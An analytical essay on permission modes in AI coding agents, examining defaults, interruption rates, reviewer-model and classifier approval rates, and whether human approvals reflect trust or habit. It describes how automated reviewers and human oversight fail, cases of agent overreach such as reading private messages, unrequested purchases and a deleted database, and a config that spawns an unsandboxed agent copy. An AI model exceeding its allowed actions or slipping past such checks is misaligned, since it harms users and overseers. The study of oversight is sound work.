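In a terminal, Claude Code users change modes with Shift+Tab. According to Anthropic, one press switches a session from auto mode to Manual. Switching back usually takes three, because the cycle passes through a mode that accepts file edits and another that only makes plans. Either change takes a second or two, so it requires almost no effort from someone who knows the modes.

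Making the change permanent is harder. The keystroke affects only the current session, and the next one starts in the default again unless the user has written another mode into a settings file. Claude Code ignores "auto" in a project's own settings file and doesn't show an error. A programmer who prefers the non-default mode must therefore learn how the settings files work or press the keys at the start of every session, which they'll sometimes forget to do.

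Users can't switch to bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks, by keystroke from an ordinary session. They have to enable it at launch, for example with an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The first time, a warning asks them to accept responsibility, and declining closes the program. The option's name is the opposite of an endorsement, since Anthropic is using it to advise against the option. OpenAI similarly calls Codex's setting without a sandbox `danger-full-access`. But these barriers mostly affect first use. Claude Code saves the user's acceptance and doesn't show the warning again, and a settings file can make bypass mode the starting mode for every session.

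Some modes also take effort after the switch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability, whereas bypassing permissions requires no maintenance. The switching rule must therefore include both the one-time effort of switching and the ongoing effort of maintenance, which is greater for a heavy user. A programmer might choose bypass mode over a sandbox to avoid the upkeep, while trusting the agent no more than a colleague who uses the sandbox does.

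Names and menus change too. Cursor once called its automatic setting "YOLO mode". In the forum thread *Where is the YOLO mode configuration in 1.0?*, a user who can't find it after an update learns that it is now called auto-run mode and is under a different tab. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company withdrew its strictest option, "Ask Every Time", from new users in May 2026. They can get the same behaviour by choosing "Allowlist", the mode in which only listed actions run unprompted, and leaving the list empty, but they have to work out that an empty list means "always ask".

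### Recommended modes and pre-ticked boxes

Companies also attach explicit advice to their defaults. Cursor describes Auto-review as the safest useful setup for most people. When auto mode first appeared, Anthropic called the existing default, Manual mode, "purposefully conservative". Months later, when it made auto mode the default, it published tests in which auto mode stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Someone who follows this advice may be acting sensibly, but they are trusting the company's judgement and may have no opinion of their own about the agent.

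The default probably also matters as a reference point, although the evidence for this comes from other kinds of choice. A programmer used to Manual mode sees auto mode as a loss of control, while one who started in auto mode sees Manual as more interruptions. If people weigh losses more heavily than gains, both will be reluctant to switch.

Inattention affects permission prompts as well as settings menus. Cursor's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) says that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. In mid-2026, Cursor put a default inside the prompt. When the agent asked to run a command, the approval card included a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Anyone who clicked "Run" or pressed Enter without unticking it approved the command and also switched their mode to Auto-review for all later sessions.

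In the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user who had deliberately chosen Allowlist complained that the setting kept reverting. The user had changed it back at least ten times, and one command that ran without approval had deleted a database. In *Run mode not respected*, Boudreaux reported the same behaviour as a violation of consent. Cursor's staff replied that the pre-ticked box was "an intentional nudge" but conceded that it wasn't clear enough about consent. In the first thread, they said the design was justified because Auto-review is safer for most people on Allowlist, who click "Run" without thinking. Unticking the box once stops Cursor from ticking it again.

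Two complaints show that a recorded switch from the default to Auto-review may not reflect a decision, though they can't establish how many people changed mode this way. In Claude Code, the user has to select a separate answer in the prompt to switch to auto mode from there, so that switch is better evidence of intent.

### Are developers too expert to follow defaults?

Programmers may be less likely to keep a default than new employees filling in pension forms, because they configure software for a living and many customize their tools heavily. Data from Anthropic offer some support for this. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, even though it isn't the default and the option's name includes a warning.

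The switching rule predicts this. Expertise makes a setting easier to find and understand, and heavy use increases the benefit of changing it, so experienced programmers who use an agent all day should be the first to leave the default. Many other users are newcomers or program only occasionally. They gain little from changing the setting and don't know the documentation, however skilled they are in other areas. Heavy users also open more sessions, so counting sessions instead of users overstates the share of people who change the default.

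Expertise helps less against inattention. The Cursor user whose database was deleted knew which mode they wanted and watched commands closely, but repeatedly missed the pre-ticked box. Experts can also overlook settings they chose themselves. A programmer who deliberately enabled bypass mode for a weekend project and saved it as the starting mode has made it a personal default, and may still be using it months later on work that needs more care.

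Some employers set the default for their developers. Garner Health, a customer named by Anthropic, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Heavy use of a default is hard to interpret even among experts. Staff at Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode. They know the product closely and may well prefer that mode, but it is also the company's internal default.

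## How far can a setting move the numbers when the users stay the same?

A permission mode itself changes how often an agent stops, whatever the user's reason for being in it. This effect can be very large in coding agents. In Codex, the average number of actions between approval stops rises from about 14 to about 3,300 when a reviewing model, rather than the user, answers the agent's approval requests. These numbers are estimates based on figures published by OpenAI.

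### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

In its standard preset, Codex asks for approval only when it needs to leave its sandbox. The Auto-review mode keeps the same sandbox but sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The two modes are easy to compare because only the reviewer differs.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, described what happened to 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 had to leave the sandbox, and each would have interrupted the user in manual approval mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

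Dividing the actions by the stops gives the average stretch in each mode:

$$\text{Manual approval: } \frac{10{,}000}{720} \approx 14 \qquad\qquad \text{Auto-review: } \frac{10{,}000}{3} \approx 3{,}333$$

The ratio is 240, while Trębacz and colleagues write that sessions stop "roughly 200x less often", a difference that rounding could explain. They call the snapshot illustrative, and the total of exactly 10,000 suggests that they scaled it from another number of actions. If so, the 3 could stand for 2.5 to 3.5 stops, and the ratio could be from 206 to 288. If 3 is instead a raw count, it is too small to give a precise ratio. A true average between 0.6 and 9 stops could plausibly have produced it, which would put the ratio between about 80 and 1,200. The effect is very large in either case, but the data are too imprecise to support the second digit of "200".

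The snapshot also describes OpenAI's own staff working in the company's environment. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the use case and the sandbox configuration.

### Would the agent have done the same things?

The calculation counts how many actions in one set each mode would have stopped, so it assumes that the agent would have proposed the same 10,000 actions under manual approval. That is unlikely to be exactly true, because both the user and the agent behave differently when prompts are on.

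Users who face many prompts find ways to reduce them. Some write allow-rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might want to run. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. Other users may give the agent shorter jobs. According to the same account, manual prompts often prevent long background sessions, so some of the work in the snapshot might never have started in manual mode.

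The setting can also change which actions the agent takes. A user who sees a prompt may notice that the agent has misunderstood the job and redirect it, which prevents many pointless actions. When the reviewing agent denies an action, Codex usually looks for another way to do the job, which can add actions.

None of this is likely to eliminate the effect. If allow-rules had covered half of the 720 requests, manual mode would have stopped 360 times, or once every 28 actions, which is still 120 times as often as Auto-review. If the rules had covered nine-tenths of the requests, manual mode would still have stopped 24 times as often.

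The choice of baseline can also raise the ratio. In OpenAI's comparison, manual mode already runs 93 percent of the actions in a sandbox, whereas Claude Code's Manual mode prompts for most file edits and shell commands even inside the project. If half of the 9,280 sandboxed actions had been such edits and commands, a product with similar rules would have stopped 5,360 times, or about once every two actions. Measured against that baseline, Auto-review would stop almost 1,800 times less often, with the same reviewing agent making the same decisions. A multiple like "200x" is therefore a property of the pair of modes being compared, not of either one alone.

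### Cursor's interruption figures

Cursor's Auto-review covers shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, other calls run in the sandbox if they can, and a classifier reviews the rest. Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks around 4 percent of the actions it reviews. The agent can often use the explanation that comes with a block to find a safer step, so only about 7 percent of chats in Auto-review mode are ever interrupted.

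Cursor, which described its sandbox for local agents in a February 2026 post, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic has published a figure that looks comparable for its customer Gusto, where about 10 percent of Claude Code sessions included a classifier denial.

| Product | Figure | Event counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.03% | Agent stops to ask the user | All actions |
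| Codex | 1% | Reviewing agent denies | Actions that need to leave the sandbox |
| Cursor | 4% | Classifier blocks | Actions the classifier reviews |
| Cursor | 7% | At least one interruption | Chats in Auto-review mode |
| Cursor | 40% fewer | Agent stops | Sandboxed compared with unsandboxed agents |
| Claude Code | 10% | At least one classifier denial | Sessions at one customer |

This table doesn't show whether Codex or Cursor interrupts its users more, because Codex's rate is per action, Cursor's is per chat, and we don't know how long the chats are. A chat contains many actions, so even a very low rate per action can produce a noticeable rate per chat. If Cursor's agent stopped at random and as rarely as Codex did in OpenAI's snapshot, three times in 10,000 actions, chats of about 240 actions would be long enough for 7 percent of them to have an interruption. If chats had only 24 actions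 each, the same 7 percent would imply ten times as many stops per action.

The 1 percent and the 4 percent both describe how a reviewing model handles the actions it receives, but the two models receive different actions. Codex sends its reviewer only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so what the sandbox allows determines how many of those requests are harmless. If a product lets its sandbox reach common download sites, many routine requests never get to the reviewer. The remaining requests are riskier on average, so the share of denials rises even if the reviewer is no stricter. The users also differ, since OpenAI's figure comes from its own staff and Cursor's from users around the world.

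Gusto's 10 percent figure measures denials, while Cursor's 7 percent figure measures interruptions. In OpenAI's snapshot, fewer than half of the denials led to an interruption. If the same was true at Gusto, blocks would have interrupted fewer than 10 percent of its sessions.

Gomes and McPeak compare the 7 percent, a share of chats, with a share of actions, mentioning that some enterprise customers previously saw roughly 40 percent of actions blocked. If each of those blocks had interrupted the user, a chat of ten actions would have had a 99 percent chance of at least one interruption. Measured per chat, the improvement for these customers could therefore be much larger than a fall from 40 to 7 suggests. However, the 7 percent is a global figure, and these customers' settings or work may have been unusual, so part of the difference may come from comparing different people.

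The other 40 percent figure, for the sandbox, means that agents get 67 percent further between stops (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). This is much smaller than OpenAI's 200-fold gain, but it doesn't show that a sandbox matters less than a reviewing model. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox handled 9,280 actions and the reviewing agent approved only 713. The gain from a sandbox depends on how many stops there were to remove, and Cursor's unsandboxed agents could already run allowlisted commands without asking.

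Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the sandbox first reached Mac users on individual plans, and that some models didn't support it. If the 40 percent comes from comparing users who had the sandbox with users who didn't, the two groups may also have differed in their employers, projects and models. Assigning the sandbox at random would remove this problem.

### What new users get in December 2026

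Most new users start in whichever of these modes is the default. The table shows the settings for someone who installs the product and changes nothing, and it excludes defaults set by employers.

| Product | What runs without asking | Who answers the rest | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in the terminal or VS Code | Reads and most edits in the project; actions that match allow-rules | A classifier; the user after repeated blocks | Shift+Tab for one session, a settings file for all |
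| Codex, in folders under version control | Reads, edits and commands in the project, without network access | The user | The `/permissions` command or the configuration file |
| Cursor | Allowlisted calls; shell commands that work inside the sandbox | A classifier; the user if the agent persists after a block | Settings > Agents > Approvals & Execution |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Common read-only commands; anything the user's own rules allow | The user | The permissions menu in the chat box |
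| Google Antigravity, enterprise version | All terminal commands, with no sandbox | No one, for commands | An administrator's settings page |

The Claude Code row follows Anthropic's guide to permission modes, and the Cursor row Cursor's guide to run modes. For Codex, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described the default shown here in May 2026. Microsoft's guide still listed the same default for Codex inside VS Code in November, and it is also the source for GitHub Copilot.

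Even the products that ask the user for approval, Codex and Copilot, ask for it on different actions. Codex has a sandbox by default and can run the project's tests there without approval. In Copilot the sandbox is a separate option, and the user has to approve the test run unless the sandbox is on or a rule allows it.

Network settings also affect how often an agent stops. Codex has to ask the user before it downloads a software library. Cursor's sandbox also blocks most of the internet, but by default it allows a list of sites that programmers commonly need, including the main download sites for JavaScript and Python libraries, so the same download can run without a prompt or a review. Trębacz and colleagues describe the requests that leave Codex's sandbox as often "mundane network calls", so a list of allowed sites could remove a good part of the 720 stops without any review by a model.

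Antigravity, Google's coding agent, has the most permissive default for commands in the table. Google's *Configure AI developer tools settings* lists "Always proceed" as the default for terminal commands in the enterprise version, with the sandbox switched off. Other defaults on the same page are strict. The agent can't open files outside its working folders, and it can't use the browser until an administrator allows it. The product refuses these actions instead of asking the user about them, so a count of interruptions would make the agent look almost entirely autonomous even though there is a good deal it can't do.

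Google's default differs from its advice to administrators, which is to make commands either wait for review or run in a sandbox. If an administrator never opens the settings, developers at the administrator's company will have long uninterrupted runs that neither they nor Google recommended.

People with personal accounts get different settings. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, an independent guide from October 2026, lists four presets, ranging from asking about every command to asking about none. The one called "Default" runs commands in a sandbox and asks before running them outside it. Its name suggests that new users start with it. They don't seem to choose it, because the setup in Google's tutorial covers the colour theme, plugins and terms of use but not permissions. A programmer who uses Antigravity at home and at work could therefore have two very different interruption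 rates.

### From fewer stops to longer runs

An agent also stops when it finishes the job, so one that stops for approval 240 times less often doesn't run 240 times longer. How much longer it runs depends on the size of the job.

Suppose that every approval stop ends a run, and that the agent otherwise works until the job is done. A job of *K* actions with an average of *p* approval stops per action then breaks into 1 + *pK* runs, so the average run has

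$$\frac{K}{1 + pK}$$

actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, *p* is 0.072 under manual approval and 0.0003 under Auto-review. A job of 50 actions has 3.6 approval stops on average in manual mode, which makes 4.6 runs of about 11 actions each. Under Auto-review it nearly always goes through in a single run.

| Actions in the job | Average run, manual approval | Average run, Auto-review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
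| 10 | 5.8 actions | 10 actions | 1.7 |
| 50 | 10.9 actions | 49 actions | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 13.7 actions | 769 actions | 56 |

The setting makes little difference for small jobs but can outweigh almost any other factor for large ones, because under manual approval the average run can't exceed about 14 actions, however large the job. The setting therefore affects how well run length reflects progress in the agents themselves. If a new model could handle jobs of 1,000 actions and the old one only 50, the average run would grow by only a quarter under manual approval but would become more than 15 times longer under Auto-review. A company that switched its default from manual approval to Auto-review between the two models would publish a rise from 11 to 769 actions, and readers might credit all of it to the model.

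Changing the default is enough to lengthen runs, even with the same model and the same jobs. In the earlier example of two products, 20 percent of users ran without manual approval when prompts were the default, and 70 percent did when prompts were off by default. If every user gives the agent jobs of 50 actions, and the runs are as long as in the table, changing the default doubles the average run per user from about 19 actions to about 38, even though users trust the agent no more than before and it makes just as many mistakes.

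These numbers depend on how the publisher averages. In manual mode, prompts split each job into more runs, so people who use it count for more in an average over runs. In that average, the same change of default raises the figure from 13 actions to 24.

Shares measured in tokens, the small units of text by which companies meter model use, tend by contrast to overstate how many people use a more autonomous setting. By the end of April 2026, according to Trębacz and colleagues, most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app came from sessions in Auto-review mode. That could be true even if most of the staff didn't use the mode. If 30 people in a group of 100 use Auto-review, and each uses three times as many tokens as each of the others because they can leave the agent working on larger jobs, they account for 56 percent of the total.

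When run length is measured in minutes, a run reviewed by a second model also counts as longer than an unreviewed run that does the same work, because each review delays the start of an action.

Two products with reviewing models can also interrupt runs at different points because their limits on denials differ. OpenAI ends a Codex run after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. Claude Code's limits, which users cannot change, are three in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent got 12 denials spread over 50 reviews, never three in a row, Codex would end the run at the tenth, while Claude Code would let it continue. If the agent instead got 25 evenly spaced denials over 1,000 reviews, Claude Code would return to prompting at the twentieth, while Codex would continue to the end. Which product appears more autonomous therefore depends on how the denials are spaced.

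A lenient reviewer also lengthens runs, whether or not its leniency is justified, because a run continues after an approved action even if the action is harmful. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on artificial cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, for example by transferring data or doing something irreversible. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of these actions and approved the rest. A reviewer that approved every request would have removed the last three stops in OpenAI's snapshot.

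## Does a high approval rate show that users trust the agent?

Human reviewers also approve nearly everything an agent asks to do, but this doesn't necessarily mean they trust it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97 percent. Trust could explain the high rates, and growing trust the increase. Anthropic wrote that such a high rate suggests many users click through reflexively, which was one of its reasons for making auto mode the default. Nearly all the requests may also be harmless, in which case a user who checks each one carefully will still approve nearly all of them.

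Trust, habit and harmless requests can all produce the same percentage. As explained earlier, the percentage also depends on which actions raise a prompt.

### How the preset selects the prompts

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and the product asks the user to approve each one. The user approves all 90 harmless actions and seven of the ten doubtful ones, so the approval rate is 97 percent. The company then changes the preset so that 80 of the harmless actions run without a prompt. The same user now sees 20 prompts and approves 17 of them, the ten harmless actions and seven of the doubtful ones, so the rate falls to 85 percent.

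The mix of prompts also limits how much the rate can reveal about the user:

| How the user treats the ten doubtful actions | Every action prompts | 80 harmless actions run unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses all of them | 90% | 50% |
| Approves seven | 97% | 85% |
| Approves all of them | 100% | 100% |

If the agent asks for approval before every action, the approval rates of the most suspicious and most trusting users differ by only ten percentage points. A rate above 90 percent is then almost guaranteed, whether or not the user trusts the agent.

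Users also change the mix of prompts. An allow rule removes prompts that the user would have approved anyway. According to Anthropic, 5 percent of users had rules that allowed any shell command by June 2026, and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad, like the one for all Python commands mentioned earlier. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A programmer who trusts the agent enough to write such a rule removes many certain approvals from the count, so growing trust can lower the approval rate. Deny rules can raise it, because they remove prompts that the user would have refused.

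The same thing happened in an experiment with real people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny all 18 actions. For a second group of 44, a model approved eight of the required actions and left the remaining ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user.

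Yan's results imply that people approved about 73 percent of their prompts in the first group and 59 percent in the second. The gap comes from eight easy approvals that the second group was never asked for, so it doesn't show that the second group was more suspicious of the assistant. On the seven overreach actions, which both groups saw, the second group was slightly more lenient, approving 46 percent against the first group's 40 percent, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

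A third group of 35 people wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They approved 67 percent of the overreach actions that reached them as prompts. This rate is high partly because it leaves out 31 such actions that their "never" rules had already blocked. Counting those as refusals lowers the rate to 58 percent, still higher than in the other groups.

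### Why did the rate rise from 93 to 97 percent?

In the example, a user who approves 70 percent of doubtful actions and all harmless ones has an approval rate of

$$1 - 0.3d$$

where *d* is the share of prompts that concern doubtful actions. The rate is 93 percent if *d* is 23 percent, and 97 percent if *d* is 10 percent. A change in the mix of prompts could therefore produce the whole rise without any change in the user.

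The mix did change between March and August. Anthropic's *Changelog* shows that in April Claude Code stopped asking about some read-only commands and some commands that first switch to the project's folder. It also gained a tool that looks through a user's past sessions and proposes allow-rules for common harmless commands. Anthropic narrowed some existing rules that month too. For example, a rule that allowed every use of the file-search command `find` no longer covered deleting files with it. In June, the mode that accepts file edits began to ask before writing files that can run code, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026).

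Most of these changes should have lowered the approval rate, because they removed harmless prompts or added riskier ones. The rate rose anyway, so something else must have pushed it up. Users may have trusted the agent more, or they may have clicked through prompts more out of habit. The agent may also have proposed fewer doubtful actions, since Anthropic released better models during these months. That would raise the rate even among users who never noticed that the agent had become more reliable.

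Another possible explanation is a change in who was answering the prompts. According to Anthropic, auto mode reached subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan in May, which gave many more people a way to stop seeing most prompts. If half of all prompts in March went to users who approve 99 percent and half to users who approve 87 percent, the overall rate would be 93 percent. If the first group's share of prompts then grew to five-sixths, the rate would rise to 97 percent without anyone changing their behavior. The mix of users could equally have shifted the other way, because the people most tired of clicking "yes" had the most to gain from auto mode.

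The two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic published no method for either, so readers don't know which dates they cover, whether they include file edits as well as shell commands, how the company counted dismissed prompts, or whether it averaged over prompts or users.

### Would a careful user approve 97 percent?

Automated reviewers offer a useful comparison because boredom and haste don't affect them. In the OpenAI snapshot described earlier, the reviewing agent approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99 percent. Cursor's classifier approves about 96 percent of the actions it reviews. Anthropic tested its own classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and it blocked 0.4 percent, which the company counts as false alarms. Automated reviewers and human users see different actions, so their approval rates aren't strictly comparable. But these rates suggest that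 most actions coding agents try to take are unobjectionable, and that an attentive reviewer would approve roughly 97 percent.

Careful reading also takes time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people deciding on an agent's requests. The median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with one that explained how the action related to earlier steps and to the user's instructions. At 200 prompts a day, those times add up to 54 minutes and almost two hours. If the agent works on a copy of the project and every change can be undone, a programmer may reasonably approve at a glance and check the result later. The quick approval then reflects confidence in the backup rather than in the agent.

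The same experiment shows how much the approval rate depends on the prompt's design, which also comes with the product. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions. Some violations were hard to spot from the request alone. For example, the agent might ask to send a file to an approved recipient after adding data that the user had said not to share. Twenty volunteers saw a short description of each action and approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests and 92 percent of the legitimate ones. Another 20 saw the fullest prompt, which quoted the user's instructions and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. They approved 24 percent of the unsafe requests and 86 percent of the legitimate ones.

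The overall approval rate was 73 percent with the short prompt and 55 percent with the full one, for the same kinds of request. The second group could see more, and nothing suggests that they trusted agents less. The groups were small, and Hossain and colleagues treat their analysis as exploratory, but unsafe approvals fell each time the prompt showed more.

Coding agents often ask users to approve a command without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains. Of the 290 user reports in the study, 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information and 80 involved automatic approval. A user who approves `python3 setup.py` may trust the agent, or may have no practical way to judge the request.

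### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

Approval of a harmless prompt doesn't show whether the user is paying attention, because attentive and inattentive users both approve it. To test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but didn't know which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt unexpectedly displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

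Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed.

With this many participants, chance could have moved the 13.6 percent by only about two points in either direction. It is less clear how well the result applies to programmers at work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, had none of their own code at risk, and may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. They were also paid to get through coding tasks. These conditions probably made them quicker to approve. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, but a refusal rate of 13.6 percent suggests that any such effect was small. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published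 the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. In a blog post, Willison (2026) agreed that constant confirmation prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but wanted more independent verification of the company's claims about attacks hidden in content that the agent reads.

People refused bad requests much more often in the two academic experiments:

| Experiment | Bad requests per person | Share refused |
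|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | 1, among many ordinary prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, all actions prompted | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The test conditions probably explain much of the gap, although the requests also differed in kind, and Yan's overreach actions were often more presumptuous than dangerous. Participants in the academic experiments had nothing to do except review, saw fewer than 20 requests, and met a bad one every two or three prompts. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and had seen only ordinary prompts before the bad one. Real programmers work in conditions closer to the testers', so the academic refusal rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work.

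The tester study also shows that an approval rate is a poor measure of the quality of review. Two reviewers could each refuse 0.4 percent of harmless commands, while one catches 89 percent of dangerous commands and the other catches 13.6 percent. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, their approval rates would be 99.51 and 99.59 percent. Rounded to the nearest whole percent, both rates would be 100, even though the first reviewer catches more than six times as many dangerous commands.

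Evidence from real projects points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The users approving actions manually did have something to lose, and they still approved harmful ones. But users choose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Someone about to work on a production database has good reason to switch to manual approval, and the agent can do more serious harm there.

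### Fatigue or experience?

In the tester study, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Either fatigue or learning would explain this. Someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and that expectation is a simple form of trust. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. People who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so they would be more likely to have seen 50 by the time the dangerous one appeared. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Even if it was random, the result could still come from fatigue, trust or both.

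Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project that wait for someone to accept them) from AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37 percent in the later half. Approval of pull requests written by humans in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

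To find out why, Yu and colleagues measured reviewers' effort. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last, and the reviewers whose approval rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues consider whether reviewers had justifiably come to trust the agents, were overloaded, or had stopped inspecting out of habit. They favour habit, because a reviewer who had only become more trusting would approve more but still inspect as closely.

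Fewer comments could mean that reviewers trust the agents more, since people usually check less when they trust something. But they could also mean that the code has fewer mistakes, which would reduce comments from even the strictest reviewer. The study acknowledges that it did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Counting comments is still more informative than counting approvals alone, because it shows that something besides the verdict changed.

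These reviewers formally approved about a third of the time, while Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt. Many code reviews end in comments without a verdict, which lowers the rate, and pull request reviewers are deciding whether to accept a finished piece of work. An approval rate measures how people respond to one kind of question, so it can't be applied to another.

### Why users reject 39 percent of plans

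In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes what to do before it edits anything. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely.

Users probably do review plans more carefully than commands. A plan is written in ordinary language, comes up once per task instead of dozens of times, and concerns what the user actually wants. People who choose plan mode have also asked for a chance to review the plan. But unlike refusing a command, rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for another draft. According to Anthropic's guide to the modes, the negative answer in the plan dialog is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. If users eventually approved every plan, and each took 1.64 drafts on average,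 they would reject 64 drafts for every 100 they approved, or 39 percent of all drafts. These users could trust the agent completely and reject drafts only to request changes, such as having the login page done before the settings page.

Refusing a command can also be a way to steer the agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 percent said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

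The tester study suggests that dangerous commands may account for very few of the refusals in Anthropic's 3 percent. Suppose that one prompt in 100 is dangerous, which is probably too high, and that users refuse 13.6 percent of those, as the testers did. Out of 10,000 prompts, users would refuse 300, but only about 14 of those refusals would stop something dangerous. A fall in refusals from 7 to 3 percent could then be mainly due to the agent getting better at understanding instructions.

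### What developers say about their own approvals

Asking people might help distinguish trust from habit if clicks can't. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share varied across the seven types in the survey, from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues point out that quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk.

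Two of Wu and colleagues' results fit poorly with the idea that quick approval simply reflects trust. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 percent) than those who knew of none (43 percent). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Many developers also approve actions quickly even though they evidently don't trust the agent's code enough to leave it unread. Among those who closely review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 percent often approve some type of action without close review.

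For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 20.6 percent said they approve requests by default and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. Both shares may be too low, since people don't readily admit to carelessness. In the same group, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.6 percent of testers who refused a dangerous command.

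In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57 percent of respondents were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker, but 82 percent were more likely to do so if the agent was working in an isolated environment. A sandbox can therefore raise the approval rate by limiting the harm from mistakes, even if users' opinion of the agent stays the same. Deadlines matter too. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and not reading anything. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and that tools shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

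Participants' approvals also did not always match their stated preferences in Yan's experiment. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle certain actions. Those in the group that wrote its own rules later approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts for actions they had said the assistant should never take.

### Did the surveys separate settings from preferences?

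Neither survey can show how much of the quick approval comes from the product's settings. Salerno and colleagues didn't record which agent each respondent used, so they can't compare people whose product asks about every edit with people whose product asks only about leaving a sandbox. Someone who approves by default may only be approving spelling corrections if the product asks about every edit, but is giving the agent network access if it asks only about leaving the sandbox.

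Wu and colleagues recorded which agents people used and asked whether they restricted the agent's access or required approval for risky actions. But they acknowledge that they didn't ask about allowlists. A developer with a good allowlist never gets prompts for routine commands, so "I often approve without close review" describes a riskier set of actions for that developer than for one with no allowlist. They also asked about one default, the choice of AI model, and only 27 percent of respondents said they usually keep the one that comes with the tool. That suggests many of these developers change settings, though choosing a model has more obvious benefits than choosing a permission mode.

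In the survey, developers rated how much autonomy they give their agents, from 1 to 5, for 11 activities such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1 percent. The remaining 70.3 percent includes individual choices about particular activities, other unmeasured influences and measurement error.

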